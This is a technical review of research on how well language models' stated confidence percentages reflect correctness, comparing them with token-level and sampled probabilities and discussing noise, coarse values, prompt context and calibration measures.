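A model writes "95%" the same way it writes anything else, by drawing tokens from a distribution. *ConfTuner* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which every whole number from 0 to 100 is a single token. Applying the softmax to the scores of those 101 tokens alone gives the probability of each number.

Freedman and Toni give an example from their experiments. At the point where the model was about to write its number, the five most probable tokens were these:

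| Number | Token probability |
| --- | --- |
| 95 | 0.803 |
| 90 | 0.179 |
| 98 | 0.010 |
| 85 | 0.007 |
| 80 | 0.001 |

With greedy decoding, the model would output 95 every time. With sampling at temperature 1, about one call in five would return something else, usually 90. The distribution has a mean of 94 and a standard deviation of about 2 points.

A model's stated probability can change when the same request is repeated. Jhang sent each of 100 requests for a probability twice, and the two replies differed on average by 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), two ratings of the same question and answer correlated at 0.63 across runs. A single stated probability from a small model is therefore noisy, and a difference of a few points between two questions means little unless each question is asked several times.

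This spread is different from the uncertainty a stated probability represents. If a model states 50% on every call, its replies have no spread, but each one represents complete uncertainty about a yes-or-no question. If it instead states 0% on half of its calls and 100% on the other half, the average is still 50%, but each reply represents certainty.

### Coarse values

Stated probabilities also tend to cluster on a few values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to classify the sentences in SST-2, a dataset of film-review excerpts labelled positive or negative, and to state its confidence each time. The model used only eight values across the whole dataset: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98%. More than half of its replies were 95%. On three other datasets it used 11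 or 12 values. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern, which persisted in both models with reasoning on or off.

When a model states only a few distinct confidence values, it is hard to set a precise threshold. Suppose a company accepts the model's label when the stated confidence is high and sends the rest to a person. On SST-2, rejecting the least confident 23.6% of labels left the remainder 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, the company would have to reject 39.7%, because the next available threshold removes a large block of labels with identical confidence.

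Coarse scores can also distort comparisons between methods. A common measure plots the accuracy of the accepted answers against the share rejected and takes the area under the curve. A coarse score gives only a few points on this curve, and joining them with straight lines adds points that no threshold can produce. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five methods using straight lines and then using a stepped curve, which avoids the problem. Counting the answers in four samples, which gives only a few possible frequencies, fell from first place (0.808) to last (0.683). Stated confidence fell from 0.758 to 0.713. The token probability of the label, which takes many values, stayed at 0.723.

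The preference for round numbers shows in the token probabilities. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that on a scale from 0 to 100, multiples of five received 92.4% of the probability among the top tokens in LLaMA-4-Maverick and 94.1% in Qwen3-235B. On a scale from 0 to 20, the shares were 67.3% and 69.8%, although multiples of five make up about the same proportion of both scales. The paper attributes the preference to the frequency of round numbers in pretraining text. The 0 to 20 scale has 21 values, and there are also 21 multiples of five from 0 to 100, so the smaller scale can help only if the model uses more of its values than it uses multiples of five on the larger one.

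Training can also limit which percentages a model states. Lin and colleagues suspected that their trained GPT-3 would state only percentages that were among its training labels.

### Averaging reports and weighting tokens

Asking several times and averaging the replies can reduce noise. Freedman and Toni used the mean of five replies. If the errors are independent, averaging five replies divides the standard deviation of the error by √5, which would reduce the typical difference for Qwen3-8B from 9.6 points to about 4. Averaging also produces values between the numbers that models state most often. But it cannot correct a bias that all the replies share, such as when a model states 95% for everything.

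Weighting the number tokens gives the same average from a single call. In Freedman and Toni's example, one multiplies each number by its probability and adds up the results:

95 × 0.803 + 90 × 0.179 + 98 × 0.010 + 85 × 0.007 + 80 × 0.001 ≈ 94

The average of many replies at temperature 1 would approach this value if the text before the number stayed the same. Lin and colleagues had already used a version of it with GPT-3's top five tokens.

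Many models write a number one digit at a time, so the weighting must work on digits. Merdjanovska and colleagues add the expected tens and the expected units:

expected value = Σ 10*d* × P(tens digit = *d*) + Σ *d* × P(units digit = *d*)

Both sums run over *d* from 0 to 9. On SST-2, digit weighting gave 630 different values instead of eight, and the company in the example above could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the labels instead of 39.7%. Over four datasets, the area under the stepped curve rose from 0.713 to 0.736, about the same as the 0.734 from averaging four stated numbers. Digit weighting cost 1.7 times as much as asking for the label alone, and averaging cost 6.8 times as much. AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, slightly below the 0.678 from averaging, and ECE barely changed. Digit weighting mostly breaks ties between answers that had the same stated number, which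 does little to improve calibration.

The formula is an approximation because the units digit depends on the tens digit. Suppose a model is equally likely to state 90 or 85, so the true mean is 87.5. If it writes 90, the interface shows only the units probabilities that follow a "9", where "0" is certain, and the formula gives 85 + 0 = 85. If it writes 85, the formula gives 85 + 5 = 90. The number 100 needs a separate rule because it has three digits.

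*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses only the first decimal digit of the stated probability. It fixes the start of the number as "0." and reads the model's probabilities for the ten digits that could follow. Each digit *d* counts as *d*/10 + 0.05, the middle of its range, so a 9 counts as 0.95.

Token weighting also requires token probabilities, which are often unavailable for the newest commercial models. Freedman and Toni could not use it on their smaller open models because the likely next tokens included words as well as numbers. It can also miss most of the variation if earlier text in the reply already determines the number. In 76% of calls using one of Jhang's formats, GPT-4.1-mini appeared to draft its numbers in prose and then copy them into the final lines. When a number is copied, nearly all the probability falls on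 that number, so weighting gives back almost the same number.

### Higher confidence in the model's own answers

A stated probability should depend on the answer, not on who gave it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this with six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They took four-option exam questions from MMLU and asked each model how confident it was in each option in turn. They used two versions of the prompt with the same question and option. In one, the option appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it. In the other, it appeared in the user's message.

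When the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, the stated percentage was 18 points higher on average. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B. The average difference was 27 points when models used a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", mapped to numbers between 0 and 1. P(True), which is the probability a model assigns to the word "true" rather than a number it states, also rose by 16 points.

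The experiment tests the effect of the answer's position in the conversation. The experimenters put each of the four options in the assistant's turn, and three of them were wrong, so the model would not have chosen many of these answers itself. The bias therefore doesn't require the model to have produced the answer. It may come from a tendency to continue a conversation consistently with the assistant's earlier turns.

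Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues applied the finding by presenting the model's answer as the user's and then asking for a probability. For stated percentages, this lowered ECE by an average of 0.18. Part of the improvement probably comes from lowering numbers that were too high, so the method could worsen an underconfident model's calibration. The method needs only a second call to the model and no access to token probabilities.

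### Correctness or commitment

Users usually read a stated probability as the chance that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested whether it is a better guide to whether the model will keep its answer than to whether the answer is right.

In the first phase of the test, a model answered a question and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence either from 0 to 100 or on a ten-step verbal scale, without being told that a decision would follow. In the second phase, the model saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which meant a fictitious user would see the answer, or to abstain, which meant the user would see "I don't know". Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs from the same confidence ratings, one for how well they separated right answers from wrong ones and one for how well they separated commitments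 from abstentions.

The study tested eight models, four that answered directly and four that reasoned first. Over 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating scale, the stated ratings predicted the model's decision better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC that was 0.16 higher on average. For token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero. The stated ratings still carried some information about correctness, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.77.

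That difference could arise without any special link to commitment. Suppose the model abstains whenever its rating, a noisy estimate of correctness, falls below some threshold. The rating would then predict the decision very well, because it determines the decision, but would predict correctness only as well as the noise allows. To address this, Kumaran used the answer's token probability as a stand-in for the model's evidence and removed the part of each verbal rating that the token probability could explain. In the models that answered directly, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed the part of the token probabilities that the verbal ratings could explain, the remainder predicted both the decision (0.63) and correctness (0.69).

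Kumaran also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Gemma 4 31B, recorded just after it had answered and before it saw the second prompt. The classifiers predicted the model's later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Shifting the activations along a direction associated with low stated confidence made the model abstain more often. The rating and the decision therefore seem to depend on a common internal state.

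Despite these results, the rating could still be an inaccurate estimate of correctness. If a model overestimates the chance that a wrong answer is right, the same error can raise its rating and lead it to commit to that answer. The part of the rating unrelated to actual correctness would then predict whether the model commits, which is what Kumaran found. Kumaran accepts that an inaccurate estimate can still count as confidence, but argues that stated confidence is organised more around commitment than around truth. Support for this argument is weaker for the reasoning models, because the token probability of their final answer is a poor measure of the evidence for it. In four of the seven comparisons available for these models, the stated rating predicted correctness better than the token probability did. On either interpretation, a high rating may be a better sign that the model will stand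 by an answer than that the answer is right.

### Five weighted estimates instead of one

Another way to deal with favourite numbers is to ask for several estimates of how likely one claim is, rather than for several candidate answers. Jhang gave models a short description of a scene and a statement about it, and asked how likely the statement was to be true. Jhang then added a sentence that made the statement more or less likely. For example, a wet street suggests rain, but less so if there is a water festival nearby. Each request was a separate call, so the model could not see its earlier number.

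In the direct format, the model gave one probability. In the other format, it gave five, each with a weight for how likely that estimate was, and Jhang took the weighted mean. The table shows how often the resulting probability was extreme (at most 5% or at least 95%), and how far the new sentence moved the probability in the right direction under the direct format. The last column shows how much that movement changed when the model gave five estimates.

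| Model | Extreme values, direct | Extreme values, five estimates | Movement, direct (points) | Change with five estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | −13.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | −7.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.4% | 4.2% | 17.6 | −2.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | −2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (low effort) | 38.8% | 22.5% | 26.6 | −2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | +0.5 |

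Extreme values became rarer in all 15 set-ups in the main tests. This helps in a study of how models respond to evidence, because a model that starts at 100% has no room to move up. But the smaller models responded much less to the evidence. With five estimates, Qwen3-8B lowered its probability after 34% of the sentences that should have raised it, compared with 14% under the direct format. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the change in response was too small to distinguish from zero.

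Averaging causes some of the loss. In 14 of the 15 set-ups, the estimate with the highest weight responded most to the evidence, followed by the weighted mean and then the plain average of the five estimates. The weights therefore seem to carry information in most models. The exception was OLMo-2-7B, which often failed to produce weights that added up to 1.

Asking for five estimates also did little to make the result more repeatable. The average difference between two identical calls fell from 9.6 to 7.7 points for Qwen3-8B but rose from 7.7 to 9.5 for OLMo-2-7B. The five estimates in a reply are not independent, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context.

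A smaller experiment with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini left the weights out of the request. Without them, both models responded more strongly to the evidence, but their five estimates varied much less, with an average standard deviation of 7 to 8 points instead of 15 to 22. The dataset records only which way each sentence should move the probability, so none of these results can show which format gives more accurate estimates.

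### Reasoning before the number

Podolak and Verma tested the effect of reasoning by controlling how much DeepSeek R1-32B, a model trained to reason, could write before giving an answer and a confidence. They added "Wait" to make the model continue if it stopped early, and cut off its reasoning when it reached the limit. They used 270 questions, some factual and some requiring mathematical reasoning.

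Without reasoning, the stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56. The AUROC rose to 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning and to 0.88 with longer reasoning. The average confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers but fell to about 80% for wrong ones. This gap helps rank the answers, but 80% is still far too high for wrong answers.

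Reasoning also made the model more accurate, but this does not seem to explain the better confidence. On the factual questions, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy hardly changed, from 51% to 53%. Podolak and Verma's explanation is that reasoning brings up other possible answers, and the final number summarises how many came up and how plausible they looked. Sampling ten short answers and measuring their semantic entropy used a similar number of tokens and did slightly better on these questions, with an AUROC of 0.89.

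Podolak and Verma checked this explanation with a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which read only DeepSeek's reasoning and predicted its final answer. They used the uncertainty of that prediction as a confidence score. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this score had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. They conclude that DeepSeek has no hidden confidence estimate that it can simply report, and must write out the alternatives first.

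The reader's results show that the written reasoning contains enough information to judge the answers about as well as DeepSeek did, but not that DeepSeek used only that information. The reader's and DeepSeek's scores had a rank correlation of 0.57, so they often disagreed about individual questions, and the reader may have drawn on its own knowledge of the subject. DeepSeek's AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions without any reasoning also suggests that some information about correctness was available before it reasoned.

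Even a little reasoning can help. Jhang asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to write two to four sentences of reasoning before stating a single probability, then measured how well the change in that probability separated sentences that strengthened a claim from those that weakened it. The AUROC rose from 0.906 to 0.919 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.863 to 0.920 for GPT-4.1-mini. Extreme values also became somewhat rarer in both models. The method did not require assigning weights or combining estimates.

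## Comparing stated probabilities with the other two

Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about how well stated probabilities match token-level and sampled probabilities, and about which of the three is the best guide to whether an answer is right. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Some studies scored different answers with different kinds of probability. Some measured whether the probabilities fell in the same order, while others measured whether they were close in size.

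### Scoring the same answer

Kim and Kang propose an alignment rule for these comparisons, under which the stated probability, the token probability and the correctness label must all refer to the same answer to the same question, and that answer must be the model's own.

Suppose a model replies "Sydney, 0.9" when asked for the capital of Australia, and the experimenter looks up the token probability of the dataset's answer, "Canberra". The stated probability and the label "wrong" apply to "Sydney", so the two probabilities are for different answers. If the token probability of "Canberra" is low, it seems to reveal the mistake, even though the model may give "Sydney" a very high token probability.

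Kim and Kang measured the effect of this error in 20 model-dataset pairs. Their token score was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The models' own answers, scored under the prompt that had produced them, averaged 0.833 when right and 0.658 when wrong. The datasets' reference answers averaged 0.460 on questions the model got right and 0.105 on questions it got wrong. This wider gap makes the token channel look better than it is. Switching to the reference answers changed which channel had the higher AUROC in 7 of the 20 pairs.

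Sampling can also break the rule. The most common answer in ten samples may be Canberra, while the one reply with a stated probability gives Sydney. Scoring each channel on its own answer then mixes differences in accuracy with differences in confidence. The experimenter can avoid this by asking the model to state a probability for the most common answer. That answer should appear in the same place in every conversation, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that its position alone can change the stated probability.

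### Agreement in order and in size

Even when the channels describe the same answers, they can agree closely by one measure and poorly by another. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Answer | Stated probability | Token probability | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The Pearson correlation between stated and token probabilities is 0.92, because both answers with a stated probability of 0.95 have higher token probabilities than both answers with a stated probability of 0.90. But the stated and token probabilities differ by 0.235 on average. A company that accepts answers above 0.8 would accept all four if it used stated probabilities, but only two if it used token probabilities.

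The stated numbers are too high relative to the token probabilities, but this explains the smaller part of the disagreement. Lowering all four stated numbers by 0.215 makes the two averages equal but reduces the average absolute difference only to 0.185. Most of the remaining difference arises because the stated numbers vary by only 0.05, while the token probabilities vary by as much as 0.59. Replacing 0.95 with 0.92 and 0.90 with 0.50 reduces the average absolute difference to 0.085. The correlation is 0.92 before and after each of these changes.

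With the same eight probabilities, which channel is better calibrated depends on how many of the answers are right. If the questions are easy and all four answers are right, the stated probabilities have an ECE of 0.075 with ten equal bins, and the token probabilities have 0.29. If the questions are hard and only answers 1 and 3 are right, the ECE of the stated probabilities rises to 0.425, and that of the token probabilities stays at 0.29.

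### Four early comparisons

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested five chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on factual questions. They concluded that stated probabilities were usually better calibrated than the models' "conditional probabilities", which they estimated from answer frequencies because many of the models did not return token probabilities. For each question, they drew ten samples, grouped answers with the same meaning, and used the most common answer's share of the samples as its probability.

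On trivia questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.078 for frequencies and 0.024 for stated probabilities. On science questions the errors were closer, at 0.219 and 0.201, but the error for stated probabilities fell to 0.056 when GPT-4 had to give four guesses with a probability for each. Stated probabilities were better mainly in how closely they matched accuracy. On a measure of ranking, GPT-4's frequencies did slightly better on the trivia questions than its stated probabilities for a single guess (0.950 against 0.937). For Claude 1, even calibration was worse with stated probabilities on the science questions, with an error of 0.265 against 0.216 for frequencies.

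This comparison broke the alignment rule, because the stated probability came from a separate reply that could contain a different answer. The sampled frequencies were also probably too high, because Tian and colleagues scored the most common answer in only ten samples and used a top-p of 0.7 for Claude. The small sample size was probably not the main cause, since doubling it for GPT-3.5 made no meaningful difference to calibration.

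Soon afterwards, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* They asked GPT-3.5 to reason, answer and state its confidence, and compared that confidence with the agreement among five samples. Averaged over five datasets, the AUROC was 0.730 for agreement and 0.564 for stated confidence.

Much of that difference came from school mathematics, where agreement had an AUROC of 0.927 and stated confidence had 0.548. The average AUROC of the stated numbers rose to 0.652 when the prompt asked for several guesses with probabilities, as in one of Tian and colleagues' formats. On the four datasets other than mathematics, this format averaged 0.67 and agreement 0.68. Over all five datasets, the format had a slightly lower ECE than agreement, at 0.178 against 0.187. The result is therefore strong evidence for agreement in mathematics,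 but weak evidence that it is better in general.

Xiong and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token probabilities in GPT-3. Token probabilities were somewhat better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, but neither measure did well. In one example from the paper, the AUROC was 0.605 for token probabilities and 0.522 for stated confidence.

Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, mainly studied whether stated confidence and token-level probability were correlated. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probability of the chosen option, rescaled over all the options. A second prompt presented the question and answer as those of "a language model" and asked for a rating on a six-step scale from "very certain" to "very uncertain". GPT-4's Spearman correlation averaged 0.42 over five datasets. The correlations for the original GPT-3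 were all close to zero, and those for two small open models ranged from −0.14 to 0.15.

An example from Kumar and colleagues suggests why stated and token-level probabilities can differ. Asked "Where did you meet your best friend since Kindergarten?", GPT-4 chose "School" with a probability of 0.99, then rated its certainty at 0.20. The 0.99 may reflect that "School" is the obvious choice among the options, and the 0.20 that no answer can be known to be right, because the question doesn't say who "you" is.

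Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, concluded that token probabilities were a better guide to whether an answer was right than stated confidence. Their prompt asked for a short answer followed by the word "certain" or "uncertain", and they averaged the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens in the same reply. To turn this average into a similar two-way label, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones on a fifth of the data. They then measured how often each kind of label matched whether the answer was right on the rest.

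| Model | Stated verdict | Token verdict | Always "uncertain" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 45.1% | 72.5% | 70.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 62.6% | 71.9% | 70.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 51.8% | 65.5% | 59.8% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 52.5% | 67.4% | 57.7% |

The last column gives the score for calling every answer uncertain, calculated from the models' accuracy. For the two open models, the token verdict scored only about two points higher. Much of its advantage over the stated verdict therefore came from the threshold, which could adapt to a dataset where most answers were wrong. The stated verdict had no such adjustment. Without any threshold, the token probabilities still generally correlated more strongly with correctness, so the threshold does not account for all of their advantage.

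Ni and colleagues also measured how well the channels agreed. Across individual answers, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.38, depending on the model and dataset. When they sorted the answers by token probability, divided them into ten bins and compared the bin averages, the correlation was as high as 0.95.

### Thirty models, one answer at a time

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a much larger study that found the same difference between individual answers and averages. It covered 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks and two tasks with free-form answers. On the classification tasks, each model gave an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10. The researchers divided the score by 10 and compared it with the token probability of the chosen option, rescaled over the permitted options. For free-form answers, they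 used semantic entropy, which is not on the same scale as stated confidence, so they measured only whether the two were correlated.

Across individual items, the average Pearson correlation on the classification tasks was 0.135. When Zhang and colleagues first averaged both channels within each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation between the averages was 0.483. (It was weaker among base models and almost absent among instruction-tuned ones when they analysed the two groups separately.)

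Average stated and token probabilities can correlate across models even when the two do not correlate across items within a model. Suppose one model states about 0.9 for everything and has token probabilities around 0.95, while another states about 0.6 and has token probabilities around 0.65. The model with the higher stated average also has the higher token average, even if neither model's stated numbers indicate which of its answers have higher token probabilities. A user deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs the correlation across items, which is the low one.

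The low correlation seems to depend heavily on how much the scores vary. If a model states 9 or 10 for almost every answer, its scores can't distinguish the answers with lower token probabilities, as with the coarse values in the previous section. In a regression over 363 combinations of model, task and prompt, a wider spread of stated scores went with both a higher correlation between the channels and a larger gap between the two numbers. A wider spread can therefore improve agreement in ranking while worsening agreement in value. Model family, version and size mattered less, and less consistently, once the regression included the averages and spreads of both channels.

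Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" from the model's internal confidence to the user, meaning that different internal states can produce the same stated number. The regression is consistent with this description but does not establish it, because it shows only correlations.

Their tests of the prompt are more direct because they changed the prompt but kept the task the same. Adding criticism, praise or an irrelevant sentence raised the stated scores and weakened their correlation with token probabilities. Telling the model to base its score on the probabilities in its final layer did not significantly improve the correlation. Leaving out the request for confidence had little effect on the token probabilities and did not change accuracy, so the weak correlation does not seem to come from the request altering the token probabilities.

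The channels can also correlate strongly when the models are often wrong, as they did on a task about humorous misspellings of film and band names. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both channels may have reflected how familiar or natural the words looked.

### Changing only the scoring context

Studies that change the prompt usually change the answer too, so it is hard to tell whether a difference comes from the score or the answer. Kim and Kang separated the two in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (earlier titled *Asking Is Not Enough*). They kept each answer, its stated probability and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probabilities.

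They used five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets. Each of the resulting 20 settings had between 734 and 1,155 questions. The models answered with greedy decoding, under a prompt from Tian and colleagues that asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang then read the token score of each guess in three contexts:

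- In the bare context, the user's message was the question followed by "Answer:", and the guess opened the model's reply.
- In the second context, the user's message was the question alone, and the reply began with "Answer:" and the guess.
- In the third, the user's message was the original request for a guess and a probability, and the reply began with "Guess:" and the guess. This was the context that had produced the answer.

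Moving from the bare context to the original prompt changed the difference in ECE between the channels by 0.287 on average. The average absolute difference in the bare context was 0.304, so the choice of context mattered about as much as the choice of channel. In 8 of the 20 settings, the channel with the lower ECE in the bare context had the higher ECE with the original prompt. Noise is unlikely to explain these eight reversals, because the 95% intervals for the difference excluded zero in both contexts.

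The token scores' average AUROC also changed, rising from 0.568 in the bare context to 0.757 under the original prompt, with an increase in every setting. The average increase of 0.189 is larger than the average difference of 0.145 between the channels in the bare context. The stated probabilities had a fixed average AUROC of 0.702, so on average they ranked answers better than the bare-context token scores but worse than the token scores under the original prompt. A uniform rescaling could not have caused this change, because AUROC depends only on order.

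The average ECE of the token scores hardly changed, from 0.309 to 0.308, because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. In the bare context, the scores averaged 0.149 and were below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings. Under the original prompt, they averaged 0.732 and were above accuracy in all 20. These higher scores were better calibrated than the bare-context scores in 8 of the 10 settings where accuracy was above 50%, and in none where it was below 50%.

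#### Which part of the prompt mattered

Kim and Kang also changed the prompt one part at a time. One of the added prompts asked only for a short guess, with no mention of probability.

| Text before the answer | Average token score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question and "Answer:" in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question, with "Answer:" in the reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Request for a short guess, with "Answer:" in the reply | 0.562 | 0.722 |
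| Request for a guess and a probability, with "Guess:" in the reply | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Most of the change came when the prompt asked for a short guess. This is probably because chat models often answer a bare question in a full sentence, which lowers the token score of "Canberra" as the first word. Asking for a short guess removes much of this uncertainty about wording.

Asking for a probability affected ranking much less. When the reply began with "Guess:", adding this request changed the AUROC of the token scores by only −0.002, though it raised their average from 0.663 to 0.732. Compared with the short-guess prompt, the original prompt changed the difference between the channels by 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC, and no reversal was clear enough to rule out noise. The headline result therefore applies largely to bare questions, since two prompts that both ask for a short answer give more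 similar comparisons.

Another reason for token scores to rise under the original prompt is that greedy decoding chose the answers under that prompt. To measure this effect, Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers with the short-guess prompt. The two sets had almost the same average score in the bare context, but under the original prompt the first set scored 0.187 higher than the second. They then repeated the comparison on the second set, which the original prompt had not produced. Moving from the bare context to the original prompt still changed the difference between the channels by 0.181 in ECE and 0.161 in AUROC. Token scores ranked the second set best under the short-guess prompt, with an AUROC of 0.775.

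#### Other choices and other models

The rule for marking answers also affected the comparison. The default rule accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. Requiring an exact match lowered accuracy and moved the ECE difference by 0.181 in the bare context, always in favour of the token scores. Under the original prompt, where the stated and token probabilities were both already too high, it moved the difference by only 0.005. Changing how calibration error was estimated changed the result by at most 0.027 on average.

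The effect of context was no smaller in four larger models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. It mostly disappeared when the models saw lettered options and replied with a letter. In that format, ECE changed by at most 0.057 for four of the five models, but by as much as 0.343 on one dataset for Qwen3.5-9B, and which channel had the higher AUROC never changed. This fits the explanation about wording, since a model has little choice in how to phrase a lettered answer.

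An unsuitable scoring context is unlikely to be the main reason for the low correlation that Zhang and colleagues found, because their classification tasks used a fixed set of options.

Stated probabilities also depend on how the answer is worded. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, Kim and Kang gave each model two correct forms of the same answer. When the forms differed, the dataset's main form got a stated probability 0.152 higher than the first alternative. By comparison, the average advantage of a correct answer over a plausible wrong one was 0.056 across all the datasets. When they used the alternative spelling on the trivia questions, the wrong answer got a stated probability 0.019 higher than the correct one.

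Kim and Kang conclude that no scoring context is neutral. If a system uses the token score to decide whether to show the model's answer, they recommend computing the score with the prompt that produced the answer. A threshold chosen in one context should not be used in another, since the same answers can have an average score of 0.149 in one and 0.732 in the other. Their experiments cover only short answers that open models gave without reasoning, so the size of the effect may be different in other settings.

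### How far context explains the early conflict

Differences in scoring context may explain the early disagreement. Tian and colleagues, who favoured stated probabilities, appear to have sampled answers to the question alone. Xiong and colleagues and Ni and colleagues, who favoured the other channels, used prompts that also asked for confidence. This is the pattern one would expect from Kim and Kang's AUROC results.

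The explanation best fits the result from Ni and colleagues. They took token probabilities from a prompt that asked for an answer of a few words and a statement of certainty, which resembles the context where Kim and Kang's token scores ranked answers best. Measuring the token probabilities of the same answers after the question alone might well have weakened or reversed the result.

Competition between wordings probably lowers token scores in the bare context, but it explains Tian and colleagues' result less well. They grouped their samples by meaning, so this competition would not have lowered their frequencies. They also found that stated probabilities were better calibrated, whereas Kim and Kang found the opposite on average, with token scores having a lower ECE than stated probabilities in all three contexts. Differences between the models seem a more likely cause. Tian and colleagues'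 clearest results came from large commercial models, and the advantage of stated probabilities was much less consistent in Llama-2-70B-Chat.

Xiong and colleagues compared agreement and stated confidence mainly by ranking, and their largest difference came from mathematics, which Tian and colleagues did not test. Kumar and colleagues also examined how confidence related to correctness, but their main result concerned whether two channels moved together, so it does not conflict with findings about which is the better guide to correctness. Context may explain part of the disagreement, but the early studies also differed in their channels, measures and tasks. Kim and Kang did not rerun the original models, so it is still unknown how much each difference contributed.

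### Stated confidence and agreement in reasoning models

When a model reasons before it answers, sampling is often the only alternative to a stated probability. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B on 17 tasks in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities.

They collected ten replies to each question, each with its own reasoning, answer and stated confidence, and repeatedly drew smaller sets of replies. For each set, they took the most common answer and scored it by the share of replies that gave it and, separately, by the average confidence in those replies. Both scores were for the same answer and were evaluated against the same correctness label, so the comparison follows the alignment rule. The table gives the AUROC for different numbers of replies,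 averaged over models and tasks. "Both" is the simple average of the two scores.

| Tasks | Stated, 1 reply | Stated, 2 | Stated, 8 | Agreement, 2 | Agreement, 8 | Both, 2 | Both, 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Sciences | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

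On average, stated confidence ranked answers better than agreement did at every number of replies where both were available. With two replies, some of the difference arises because the answers either match or differ, so agreement can only be 1 or 0.5. Many questions therefore share a value and can't be ranked against each other. With eight replies, agreement has more possible values, and the difference is smaller.

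There were exceptions where agreement did better than stated confidence. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, agreement had an AUROC of 0.900 with eight replies, and stated confidence had 0.817. Both estimates are uncertain because the dataset has only 60 problems, and Del and colleagues found that a simpler request for confidence considerably improved the result for stated confidence. On 1,101 law questions, agreement had an AUROC of 0.668 and stated confidence had 0.594. Agreement was also slightly ahead in physics and engineering with eight replies.

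These results differ from those of Xiong and colleagues, who found agreement far better than stated confidence in school mathematics. On the same dataset, with five replies, Del and colleagues' reasoning models had an AUROC of 0.682 for agreement and 0.759 for stated confidence. Reasoning seems to be part of the cause. When Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at low and high reasoning effort, agreement predicted correctness much less well at high effort, while stated confidence still predicted it well. Podolak and Verma's explanation would account for this. If the alternative answers come up within a single chain of reasoning, the stated confidence can reflect them, and the samples disagree less.

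A low sampling temperature could also have made agreement less informative. Del and colleagues sampled Qwen and DeepSeek at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which makes replies more alike, but sampled gpt-oss-20b at a temperature of 1 with no top-p cut-off. On the school mathematics questions, with eight replies, the AUROC for stated confidence was 0.18 higher than for agreement with Qwen, but only 0.01 higher with gpt-oss-20b. Temperature can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gap was also only 0.01 with DeepSeek. On another set of mathematics questions, gpt-oss-20b had the largest gap of the three models, with an AUROC of 0.886 for stated confidence and 0.752 for agreement.

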